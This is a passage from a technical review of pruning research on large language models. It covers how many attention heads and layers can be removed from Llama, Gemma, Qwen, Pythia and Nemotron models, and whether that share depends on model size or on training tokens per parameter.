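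In a follow-up paper, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) report better accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral NeMo 12B when they keep the heads and narrow everything else. They also made a version of the Llama model without 16 consecutive blocks, which contain half of its attention layers. After 94 billion tokens of retraining, this version scored 58.7% on MLMU, compared with 60.5% for a narrowed version of the same size. On GSM8K, it scored 16.8%, compared with 41.2%. The GSM8K gap shrank after both models were further trained to follow instructions, with the shortened model at 71.1% and the narrowed one at 79.8%, though the test format had also changed.

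Many heads could be redundant despite this, because the Minitron teams were trying to reach a fixed number of parameters and heads contain few of them. Deleting a third of the heads in every layer of Nemotron-4 15B would save about 0.8 billion parameters, while deleting a third of the MLP units saves about 3.2 billion. Even a head that contributes very little may not be worth deleting for so small a saving. Minitron also removes the same number of heads from every layer, including the layers where they matter most.

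### Searching for the layers that can do without attention

NVIDIA's *Puzzle* method lets each layer have a different shape. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) prepared six options for each of the 80 attention layers of Llama-3.1-70B. These were the original layer with eight sets of keys and values, versions with four, two or one, a linear function of each token's own representation, and no attention. They reduced the number of sets by averaging the existing key and value matrices, and kept the heads that shared them. They also prepared nine options for each MLP layer, ranging from full width to removing the layer.

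They trained each replacement separately to imitate the block it would go into, using about a billion tokens. Then they put one replacement at a time into the intact model and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the original's. If $s_{ij}$ is the divergence caused by option $j$ in layer $i$, a solver looks for the combination with the lowest total:

$$\min_x \sum_{i}\sum_j s_{ij}\,x_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every layer } i$$

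Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The combination must also meet limits on memory and speed. Finally, the assembled model goes through distillation as a whole.

The sum is accurate only if the damage from separate replacements adds up, which it doesn't when one component backs up another. The final distillation may help the model recover from the resulting errors.

The table shows three models that NVIDIA built this way. The layer counts for the last two come from *FFN Fusion* (Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues, 2025), and most of the 253B figures come from *Llama-Nemotron* (NVIDIA, 2025). The scores were measured before any further training to follow instructions or reason.

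| | Nemotron-51B | Nemotron-49B | Nemotron Ultra 253B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
| Attention layers removed | some, mostly deep | at least 28 of 80 | about half of 126 |
| Training on the assembled model | 45 billion tokens | about 40 billion | 153 billion |
| MMLU, original and smaller model | 81.7% and 80.2% | 81.7% and 81.0% | 88.6% and 88.1% |
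| RULER at 128,000 tokens | – | 52.3 and 49.6 | 73.7 and 83.2 |

Nemotron-51B kept 98.4% of the original model's accuracy, averaged over 11 tests. Its largest relative loss was on summarization, where it kept 93.4%. Even the 253B model used only 153 billion training tokens, about 1% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train the original models.

In both later models, the attention-free layers start just past the middle and end about a tenth of the way from the top. In the 49B model they form two runs, layers 42–51 and 53–70. In the 253B model they form a single run of 50, layers 66–115. This placement fits the results from dropping layers without retraining, where the deep attention layers also mattered least.

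In these regions even the order of the MLP layers hardly matters. When Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues reversed the order of several runs of MLP layers in the 49B model, accuracy barely changed. They also merged 49 consecutive MLP layers of the 253B model into four wide ones, so that layers within each merged group ran in parallel instead of in sequence. Before retraining, MMLU accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%. Deleting MLP layers from these regions did much more damage than merging them.

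The larger model lost a larger share of its attention layers, but NVIDIA set different speed and memory targets for the two models. The solver removes as much as it must to meet those targets, so these shares don't measure how much each model could have lost.

Shrinking Llama-3.1-405B to 253 billion parameters removed 152 billion, of which about 36 billion came from removing half of the attention layers, at about 0.57 billion each. Most of the rest came from narrower MLP layers. Removing the attention layers was still worthwhile because it halved the key-value cache.

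That also explains why NVIDIA's two methods treat attention differently. Minitron is designed to reduce the number of parameters and keeps the heads, while Puzzle is designed for speed with many users or long texts, where the cache takes up a lot of memory. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues found that their solver removed attention from some layers even when the speed target was loose, but never removed an MLP layer. They take this as a sign that MLP layers are more fundamental. It may also reflect the options available, because the solver could shrink an MLP layer to 10% of its width, while every attention option short of removal kept all the query heads.

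Some of the smaller models' gains came from further training rather than pruning. On Arena Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the 253B model scored 71.8% before training to follow instructions and 84.9% afterwards, compared with 72.6% for Llama-3.1-405B. The 253B model's higher RULER score came after extra training that included very long texts. Nemotron-51B, which NVIDIA trained only on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, performed worse beyond 64,000 tokens. NVIDIA has since extended the method to mixture-of-experts models in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026).

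### What retraining can hide

A good score after retraining doesn't show that the deleted heads had no effect, because the remaining parts of the model may have learned to perform the same functions, as in the translation model of Voita and colleagues.

Minitron shows how much pruning damage retraining can repair. Muralidharan and colleagues pruned Nemotron-4 15B to 32 heads per layer, with a narrower representation and narrower MLP layers. The pruned model's loss on ordinary text fell from 7.18 (a perplexity of about 1,300) to 2.05 (about 8) after only 1.8 billion tokens of distillation. The deleted parts had clearly mattered to the original model, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from removing heads.

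The surviving weights matter too. A model of similar size that started from random weights only got its loss down to 3.95 (a perplexity of about 52) after the same brief training. The pruned model had therefore kept much of what the original had learned, and the retraining mostly readjusted the remaining parts to work together again.

Puzzle tests whether the choice of layers still matters after retraining. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues trained several 70B derivatives on 10 billion tokens each. The one chosen by the solver scored 79.7% on MMLU. A random selection of the same trained replacements, with the same speed target, scored 66.0%, and the original architecture with random weights scored 23.4%, about the same as guessing. This much training can't rebuild a model from random weights or fully make up for a poor selection. The attention layers the solver removed were probably less important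 than most, even if they weren't idle.

The same team also made a version in which the solver could only keep or delete each layer, with no replacements and no training. It scored 75.4% on MMLU, 6.3 points below the original. This is the most direct evidence of redundancy in the Puzzle experiments, because the model was not trained to recover the missing functions. But the solver could delete MLP layers as well as attention layers, so the drop in score may overstate the effect of removing attention.

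### Models designed with few full-attention layers

Some recent models were trained from the start with ordinary attention in only some layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses it in one layer out of four, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H relies mostly on Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each one. These models show that a capable language model can use ordinary attention in far fewer layers than Llama does.

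Models designed with only a few full-attention layers provide much less evidence about whether the heads in an ordinary model are redundant. Their other layers still move information between tokens, but with less computation. Because the model has this design from the start, training can put work that needs exact recall into the few full-attention layers. An ordinary model may spread the same work over many layers, so deleting most of them after training could break it.

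The converted Llama models are better evidence on this point. The 253B model has 50 consecutive blocks that move no information between tokens. It still needed retraining, but no substitute for attention in those blocks.

NVIDIA has also compressed Nemotron-H, using a simpler version of Puzzle to reduce it from 56 to 47 billion parameters. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues report that the smaller model kept 99.94% of the original's average accuracy on four tests. So a model with few attention layers can still lose many parameters with little loss of accuracy on these tests. But this result covers the whole model, so it doesn't show whether those few attention layers are harder to remove than Llama's.

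## Whether the prunable fraction rises with parameter count

Neither the compressed Llama models nor the contrast between BERT and OPT-66B can show how redundancy changes with size. BERT and OPT-66B differ in tasks and training, and BERT attends to text in both directions, while OPT-66B attends only to earlier tokens. Michel and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues also didn't share a standard for how much loss was acceptable.

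A fair comparison uses the same removal method and the same test on several sizes of one model family. Researchers have published such comparisons for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, and their results conflict.

### Attention layers in Llama-3 and Llama-2

The clearest evidence that larger models are more redundant comes from Llama-3. He et al. removed half of the attention layers from the 8B and 70B versions and averaged accuracy over four multiple-choice tests (HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA and Winogrande). Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 55.4% for the 8B model, but only from 75.1% to 73.3% for the 70B model.

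It is more informative to compare how many layers can be removed from each model for the same loss in performance. Both models lost exactly 1.8 points at one of the settings tested, so they can be compared at that loss.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers in the intact model | 32 | 80 |
| Layers dropped for a loss of 1.8 points | 12 | 40 |
| Share dropped | 37.5% | 50% |
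| Attention layers kept | 20 | 40 |
| Heads in those layers | 640 | 2,560 |

The larger model has the higher prunable fraction, but it needs twice as many attention layers to perform this well. Each of its layers has 64 heads instead of 32, so it needs four times as many heads in total.

The size of the gap is uncertain because He and colleagues tested the 8B model only in steps of four layers and the 70B model, near its limit, only in steps of eight. If a loss of two points is acceptable, the limit is between 12 and 15 layers for the 8B model (38–47%) and between 40 and 47 for the 70B model (50–59%). These ranges don't overlap, so the 70B model's prunable fraction is fairly certain to be higher, but the difference could be anywhere from 3 to 21 percentage points.

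In the same group's Llama-2 results, the direction of the trend depends on what they removed. The table gives the loss in average accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests, calculated from their figures.

| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of attention layers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40% of attention layers | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% of attention layers | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 10% of MLP layers | 1.3 | 1.4 |
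| 20% of MLP layers | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 10% of whole blocks | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| 20% of whole blocks | 7.5 | 19.5 |

Removing attention layers again hurts the 70B model less than the 13B model, although the difference is small once half of them are gone. But removing whole blocks hurts the 70B model much more. With a fifth of the blocks removed, the 13B model's MMLU score falls only from 55.1% to 53.8%, while the 70B model's falls from 68.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing.

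### Whole blocks in Gemma-3 and other families

Sok and colleagues found the opposite trend for whole blocks in three sizes of Gemma-3. They removed the blocks whose heads attend most to the first token and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing one block in eight multiplied perplexity by 1.96 in the 4B model, 1.70 in the 12B model and 1.61 in the 27B model. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average error, so these ratios mean the error rose by 0.67, 0.53 and 0.48.

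The trend is less convincing when other amounts and selection rules are included. The table gives perplexity after removal divided by perplexity before it.

| Blocks removed | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16, most first-token attention | 1.24 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| 1 in 8, most first-token attention | 1.96 | 1.70 | 1.61 |
| 1 in 4, most first-token attention | – | 6.3 | 3.0 |
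| 1 in 8, least change to the representation | 2.04 | 3.39 | 1.84 |
| 1 in 8, working down from the top | 4.5 | 4.6 | 26.5 |

The middle-sized model suffered most when Sok and colleagues removed one block in 16, but the largest suffered by far the most when they removed blocks from the top down, starting just below the last one. A size trend can therefore reflect how well the rule for choosing blocks suits each model. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion from three model families and seven search methods. Choosing blocks to optimize a different objective produced a qualitatively different pattern of removals, so a model's layers may have no single ranking.

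These experiments remove an MLP layer along with each attention layer. Removing MLP layers usually hurts performance more than removing attention layers, so a model could have many redundant heads and still perform poorly when it loses whole blocks.

The prunable fraction can differ more between model families than between model sizes. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed runs of consecutive blocks from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each number of blocks, they chose the run whose input and output were most similar, then briefly trained the pruned model to repair the connection between the remaining blocks. As they removed more blocks, MMLU accuracy typically stayed nearly constant, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of blocks in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral-7B,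 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first generation of Qwen models.

Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B are about the same size and have 32 blocks each, but they could lose roughly 14, 11 and 6 blocks respectively. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model can be pruned.

Gromov and colleagues write that larger and deeper models, such as Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, are broadly more robust. They suggest that smaller models may have had more training for their size, which could leave fewer spare parameters, or that deeper models can lose more layers in absolute terms. But Llama-2-70B's performance drops suddenly when 40–50% of its layers are removed, so the largest model doesn't stand out from the rest of its family.

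Gromov and colleagues' result for Llama-2-70B also conflicts with that of He and colleagues, whose pruned version had already lost most of its MMLU ability with 20% of its blocks removed. The further training explains little of the difference, since Gromov and colleagues found that it improved MMLU only modestly. A likelier reason is the choice of blocks. He and colleagues scored each block separately, which ignores how several small changes add up, while Gromov and colleagues measured the change across the whole run of removed blocks. If so, the apparent fragility of Llama-2-70B in the earlier table may come mostly from a poor choice of which blocks to remove.

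### Individual heads in Gemma-3, Pythia and Qwen2.5

Experiments that remove individual heads address the original question more directly, and they show little effect of model size. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the heads, average multiple-choice accuracy fell by 2.4 points in Gemma-3-4B and 2.2 points in Gemma-3-12B. The larger model also lost less under two other rules for choosing which heads to remove.

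Tests with written answers gave mixed results. Removing 12.5% of heads lowered the score on GSM8K mathematics problems from 39.2% to 26.3% in the 4B model but only from 71.5% to 66.7% in the 12B model. The 12B model lost more than the 4B model on TriviaQA (3.3 points against 1.7) and on the programming test HumanEval (2.5 against 0.7).

Two Pythia models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, allow an unusually clean comparison because both have 1,024 heads. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave each head a gate that was either fully open or fully shut. They trained only the gates, not the model's weights, and penalized open gates and any increase in the model's error. They did this once with Wikipedia text and once with LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word.

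| Model | Heads removed, Wikipedia | Perplexity before and after | Heads removed, LAMBADA | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 (38.7%) | 7.56 and 7.32 | 249 (24.3%) | 17.35 and 17.51 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 (36.5%) | 6.90 and 6.73 | 244 (23.8%) | 14.80 and 14.95 |

The larger model has nearly two and a half times as many parameters, yet almost the same number of heads could be removed. Removing the same numbers of heads at random also did similar damage to both models, multiplying perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.4 in the smaller and 2.5 in the larger.

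Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro kept the set of gates that gave the lowest error relative to the intact model during 1,000 training steps; they didn't look for the largest number of heads that either model could lose. The similar counts may therefore partly reflect the shared training settings. But with those settings, GPT-2 XL lost 729 of its 1,200 heads (61%) on Wikipedia text, and its perplexity improved. GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, so here too the difference between families is much larger than the difference between sizes.

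Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report results for five sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the share of heads they could zero within their 1% margin, using whichever score worked best for each model and test.

| Model | MMLU | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.4% | 11.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8% | 10.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5% | 15.7% | 28.7% |
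| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 10.8% | 26.1% |

The prunable share of heads shows no steady trend with model size on MMLU or WinoGrande. It tends to rise on PIQA, but on that test the instruction-tuned 7B model could lose only 11.5% of its heads, compared with 28.7% for the base version. Instruction tuning at a single size therefore changed the share more than the whole range of sizes did. The thresholds were about five percentage points apart, so the difference on MMLU between 7.5% at 7B and 11.0% at 14B is smaller than the gap between adjacent thresholds.

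Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that attention behaves similarly across sizes until a model becomes large. They base this on the Qwen2.5 models, which have similar distributions on most of their scores up to 7B but differ at 14B. One model is weak evidence for such a threshold, and part of the difference arises because Qwen2.5-14B uses the first token as its sink, unlike Qwen2.5-7B. A score based on first-token attention will therefore differ between the two models even if the same share of heads is inactive.

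The Llama results show another way a size comparison can mislead. Under the best score for identifying inactive heads, 17.1% of heads were inactive on MMLU in Llama-3.1-8B but only 8.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. This gap may not be due to size alone, because Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and retraining it, which may have removed some of the redundancy. In the instruction-tuned versions the order is reversed, with 11.0% at 8B and 13.0% at 3B.

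*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measures redundancy without pruning, by scoring how well a linear function of a token's own representation predicts an attention layer's output. A score of 1 means that attention adds nothing new. The average is 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for the larger GPT-2 Medium. But a GPT-2 trained from scratch for the same paper had reached only 0.72 after 300,000 steps, so differences in training can matter as much as this difference in size. Even a predictable output may be necessary, since later layers can depend on it.

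### What else changes with parameter count

Even within one family, developers change several things when they build a larger model, as in the Qwen3 configurations listed in *BOSCH* (2026). The totals and the last column are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Sets of keys and values per layer | Heads per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | 448 | 8 | 2 |
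| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 1,152 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 32 | 1,536 | 4 | 8 |

More parameters don't always mean more heads. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, the same number as Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has slightly fewer than Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't obvious whether to compare it by total or active parameters. The mismatch between parameters and heads is larger across families. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads, less than a quarter as many as Qwen3-4B, and Sok and colleagues suggest that this is why removing single heads affects it more.

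Gromov and colleagues emphasize the change in depth. The final representation is a sum, so if all the blocks added equal amounts, each would supply about 3% of it in a 32-block model and about 1% in an 80-block one. Removing one block should then do less harm in the deeper model. This doesn't explain why a larger *share* of the blocks could be removed, because half of the blocks supply half of the sum at any depth. The share rose in Llama-3 because the total number of attention layers grew two and a half times while the number of necessary layers only doubled.

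Grouped-query attention often changes with model size too. Llama-2-70B uses it and Llama-2-13B doesn't, so differences between them can't be attributed to size alone. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B both use it, but four heads share each set of keys and values in the smaller model and eight do in the larger. Heads that share keys and values might duplicate one another more often, which would raise the prunable fraction. But dropping a shared set could also do more damage, because more heads depend on it. These comparisons don't measure the size of either effect.

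Baseline accuracy also changes. Weak models score closer to chance, so a limit on accuracy loss set in percentage points makes them look more redundant. This might help explain the high figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B on MMLU. In the Llama-3 comparison, the same limit is stricter for the larger model. Guessing would average about 31%, so a loss of 1.8 points is 5.0% of the 8B model's advantage over guessing and 4.1% of the 70B model's. Correcting for the baseline would slightly widen the gap between the two models.

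A larger, stronger model may also score the right answer further above the alternatives, so it takes more damage to change its choice. The model could then look more redundant on multiple-choice tests even if pruning disrupted its internal computation just as much. Training length also differs, since smaller models often get more tokens per parameter than larger ones in the same family.

### How well the evidence supports a general rule

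The evidence doesn't support a rule that the prunable fraction rises with parameter count. It does rise for attention layers in both generations of Llama, and the difference in Llama-3 is large when half of the layers are removed. But each Llama comparison has only two sizes, and the larger model is at least twice as deep. The Pythia pair, which has the same number of heads at both sizes, shows no increase. So adding layers and heads may matter more than adding parameters, although the Pythia comparison stops at 6.9 billion parameters and the Llama comparisons reach 70 billion.

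The prunable fraction appears to depend on the model family. The clearest evidence comes from Gromov and colleagues, who found fractions ranging from 20% to at least 45% among models of about 7 billion parameters. But families differ in architecture, training data and training length, and these experiments don't show how much each contributes to the variation.

A third possibility is that larger models become more redundant on broad tests while some specific functions become more fragile. This would reconcile the Llama results with the roughly constant share of retrieval heads and with the weaker repair that *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports in larger Pythia models.

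The direct evidence on specific abilities is mixed. Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K score after losing an eighth of its heads, compared with 67% for Gemma-3-4B, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were more fragile. The pruned Pythia models lost most of their ability to recite passages from their training data, but size made little difference. Given the first 32 tokens of 20,000 passages that the intact models could continue word for word, the pruned 2.8B model continued 2,875 correctly and the pruned 6.9B model 3,500. With prompts of 16 or 50 tokens, the smaller model did better.

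These experiments don't measure both halves of the third possibility in the same models across a wide range of sizes. The Llama-3 models would be a good place to start, because removing 12 attention layers from Llama-3-8B and 40 from Llama-3-70B lowers each model's score on multiple-choice tests by 1.8 points. If larger models become more fragile in specific functions, the pruned 70B model should lose more than the pruned 8B model when both are tested on finding a fact in a long prompt.

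## Training tokens per parameter as a rival explanation

Llama-3-70B can lose a larger share of its attention layers than Llama-3-8B, but it also had much less training for its size. Its redundancy might therefore come from short training and not from scale. Bansal and colleagues raise this possibility for OPT-66B. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. OPT-66B saw few training tokens for its number of parameters.
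2. A model with so little training hasn't learned to use all its capacity.
3. The unused capacity includes whole attention heads, so removing them does little harm.
4. With longer training those heads would take on work, and the model could spare fewer of them.

If this is right, the OPT-66B result describes how Meta trained one model and says little about large models in general.

The standard for "few" comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022. As Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, that study modelled a language model's error as

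$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The cost of training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. OPT-66B's training text contained about 180 billion tokens, or 2.7 per parameter. For the same cost, Meta could have trained a model with about 24 billion parameters on 490 billion tokens.

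This supports the first step of the argument but not the second. In the formula, adding parameters always lowers the error, even when adding data would lower it more for the same compute, so a model can be too large for its compute budget and still use every head.

Bansal and colleagues' idea of undertraining covers more than a shortage of tokens. They write that large models may be undertrained "for in-context learning", and they suggest adding training objectives that reward prefix matching and copying, which would change what a model learns as well as how long it trains.

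### Why model families can't separate size from training

The table gives approximate training tokens, as the developers report them, and the resulting ratios.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 180 billion | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 trillion | 154 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15 trillion | 214 |
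| Pythia-70M | 300 billion | 4,286 |
| Pythia-12B | 300 billion | 25 |

Within each family, the larger model has fewer tokens per parameter, because the developers trained every size on about the same amount of text. Suppose the prunable fraction $f$ depends on both size and training:

$$f = a + b\log N + c\log\frac{D}{N}$$

When $D$ is the same for every model in the family, this becomes

$$f = (a + c\log D) + (b - c)\log N$$

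A comparison within the family can only measure $b - c$. With base-10 logarithms, the prunable fraction would rise by ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in size whether size alone matters ($b = 0.1$, $c = 0$) or training alone matters ($b = 0$, $c = -0.1$). Repeating the OPT-66B experiment on the smaller OPT models would therefore not separate the two effects.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* finds that larger Pythia models repair less damage, but this could also be because they had fewer training tokens per parameter. Gupta and colleagues treat Pythia's shared training text as a control for training exposure. The shared text equalizes total tokens, but tokens per parameter still fall from 732 at 410 million parameters to 25 at 12 billion.

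Earlier checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) allow a rough test of this explanation. After 5,000 steps, Pythia-410M had seen about 10.5 billion tokens, or 26 per parameter, almost the same as the finished 12B model. Gupta and colleagues measured copy suppression at that checkpoint but did not report how much repair occurred there. If the early 410M model repaired as little as the finished 12B model, training would look like the better explanation. But a model this early in training might not do the name task reliably.

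The two Pythia models that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned don't fit a simple undertraining explanation. Pythia-2.8B had 107 tokens per parameter and Pythia-6.9B had 43, yet both could lose about the same share of heads. In the formula, that makes $b$ and $c$ roughly equal. If short training did leave more heads redundant, larger models would have to be *less* redundant at equal tokens per parameter for the two effects to cancel. A simpler explanation is that neither effect is large over this range.

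### Heavily trained models and low-precision weights

The main evidence that longer training leaves less slack comes from quantization. Kumar and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens each, then rounded their weights to fewer bits. The increase in error followed

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where $P$ is the number of bits per weight. The exponents $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ came out similar, so the damage depends mostly on tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, which makes rounding more harmful.

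*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern across more than 1,500 quantized Pythia checkpoints, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its fitted formula is

$$\delta \approx 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

For a given model, doubling the training tokens raises the damage by 44%. With the same number of tokens, the damage is 41% lower in a model ten times as large. But with the same number of tokens *per parameter*, the damage grows in proportion to $N^{0.299}$, so it roughly doubles in a model ten times as large. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion. The formula from Kumar and colleagues implies that size has little effect once the ratio is fixed, so the two formulas conflict on whether size matters in its own right.

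Gupta and colleagues found that rounding only the retrieval heads to 4 bits does more harm in larger Pythia models. This doesn't contradict the Pythia formula, which describes how error on ordinary text changes when the whole model is quantized.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute that the number of training tokens drives the damage from quantization. They quantized checkpoints of models with up to 32 billion parameters from six open training projects. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early and then stayed fairly flat for about 10 trillion tokens. It jumped only when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights.

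Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a model with 160 million parameters on six amounts of text, from 12 to 100 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage from 4-bit rounding was about the same in every run, although tokens per parameter rose from 75 to 625. When they used the schedule from Kumar and colleagues, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. They conclude that the earlier studies mistook an effect of the schedule for an effect of the data.

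Even if heavy training makes models sensitive to rounding, it may not leave them with fewer redundant heads. Rounding changes every weight slightly, while removing a head deletes a few weights completely. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* suggests that undertrained models tolerate rounding because their weights are still changing so much that small errors don't matter. A model could tolerate rounding for this reason even if it used all its heads.

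A small experiment by He and colleagues suggests that a model's tolerance for losing attention layers is partly separate from its tolerance for rounding. Rounding Llama-2-13B to 4 bits lowered its average on four tests from 66.2% to 66.0%. With eight attention layers already dropped, the same rounding lowered it from 66.2% to 65.9%, so dropping the layers had barely reduced the model's tolerance for rounding.

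*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining also makes some models perform worse after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, too, changes weights throughout a model, so this result is only indirect evidence about heads.

### Attention layers after longer training

Llama 2 and Llama 3 allow a more direct comparison. Their 70B versions have the same number of layers and heads, but Llama-3-70B was trained on about 7.5 times as many tokens. The table, calculated from He and colleagues' results, shows how much average accuracy on HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA and Winogrande falls when half of the attention layers are dropped.

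| Model | Tokens per parameter | Attention layers | Loss with half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 29 | 80 | 2.3 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 154 | 40 | 2.1 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 214 | 80 | 1.8 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,875 | 32 | 12.2 points |

If longer training made redundant attention layers useful, Llama-3-70B should lose more performance than Llama-2-70B when attention layers are dropped. It loses slightly less, and the gap widens with 48 layers dropped, when Llama-3-70B loses 4.1 points and Llama-2-70B loses 6.1. Llama-3-70B was also trained on about 80 times as many tokens per parameter as OPT-66B, so a model can have many redundant attention layers without extremely short training. The comparison between the two Llama models isn't perfectly controlled, because Meta also changed the training data and the tokenizer.

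Llama-3-8B fits the undertraining argument better, because it has by far the most training tokens per parameter and loses by far the most accuracy. Training might remove redundancy only at very high ratios, perhaps above several hundred tokens per parameter. But this is based on one model, which also has the fewest parameters and layers in the table.

He and colleagues also computed importance scores during the training of a single model, MAP-Neo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They did this every 500 billion tokens up to 4.5 trillion. Attention layers scored lower than MLP layers at every stage. The MLP scores rose gradually, while the attention scores changed much more slowly. He and colleagues conclude that redundancy is inherent to attention layers.

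The test does not fully support that conclusion. The first checkpoint already had 71 tokens per parameter, about 26 times as many as OPT-66B, so the test would have missed any change very early in training. He and colleagues also used only the scores and did not remove layers from the checkpoints to see whether accuracy fell by a similar amount in each.

The rising MLP scores suggest that training makes MLP layers less dispensable. If so, OPT-66B, which was trained on so few tokens per parameter, should have had many dispensable MLP layers, but only 10–20% of them could be removed. Undertraining alone doesn't explain why the model's redundancy was mainly in its attention heads.

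Some redundancy grows with training. *Learning to Forget Attention* reports that the redundancy score of a GPT-2 trained from scratch rose from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000, meaning that attention added less new information as training went on. This was one small model, but sink tokens also develop during training and let heads go dormant. Longer training may therefore put some heads to use while making others dormant, so the last step of the argument is the weakest.

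### Whether an untrained model can be redundant

The 2026 study by He and colleagues reports redundant attention layers even in randomly initialized models, which haven't been trained on any text. Redundancy here can't mean the fraction of heads that can be pruned without lowering a test score, because an untrained model performs at chance and that fraction would be 100% on any accuracy test. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* treats redundancy as depending on both a model and an objective, and an untrained model doesn't yet meet any objective.

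But it can have attention layers that barely change the representation. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes how, at initialization, a layer that attends equally to all tokens gives every token the same output. Averaging also makes that output small. The average of 400 unrelated value vectors of length 1 has a length of about $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. Adding it at right angles to a representation of length 1 gives an importance score of about 0.001. An MLP layer doesn't average over tokens, and if its output had length 1 and was also at right angles to the representation, the layer would score 0.29.

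Averaging alone can therefore produce a low score before the model has learned anything, which is a reason for caution about low scores in trained models. It doesn't refute the undertraining argument, which also implies that no head does useful work before training starts. Only heads that remain dispensable after long training would count against that argument, and the results for Llama-3-70B are better evidence that some do.

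By contrast, the untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no duplication between heads, so training creates at least one kind of redundancy.

### An experiment that could separate the two

To measure the effects of size and training separately, researchers would have to vary both and apply the same removal test to every model. A small experiment might use three model sizes and three ratios of training tokens to parameters. The cells give the training tokens for each model.

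| Parameters | 3 tokens per parameter | 30 tokens per parameter | 300 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 12 billion | 120 billion |
| 4 billion | 12 billion | 120 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 40 billion | 120 billion | 1.2 trillion | 12 trillion |

Each row shows the effect of longer training at one model size, and each column shows the effect of size at one ratio of tokens to parameters. In an ordinary model family, size and ratio change together, so the family covers only a diagonal of the table, as the three models trained on 120 billion tokens do. If undertraining explains the redundancy, the prunable fraction should fall from left to right and stay about the same down each column. If size explains it, the fraction should rise down each column and stay about the same along each row.

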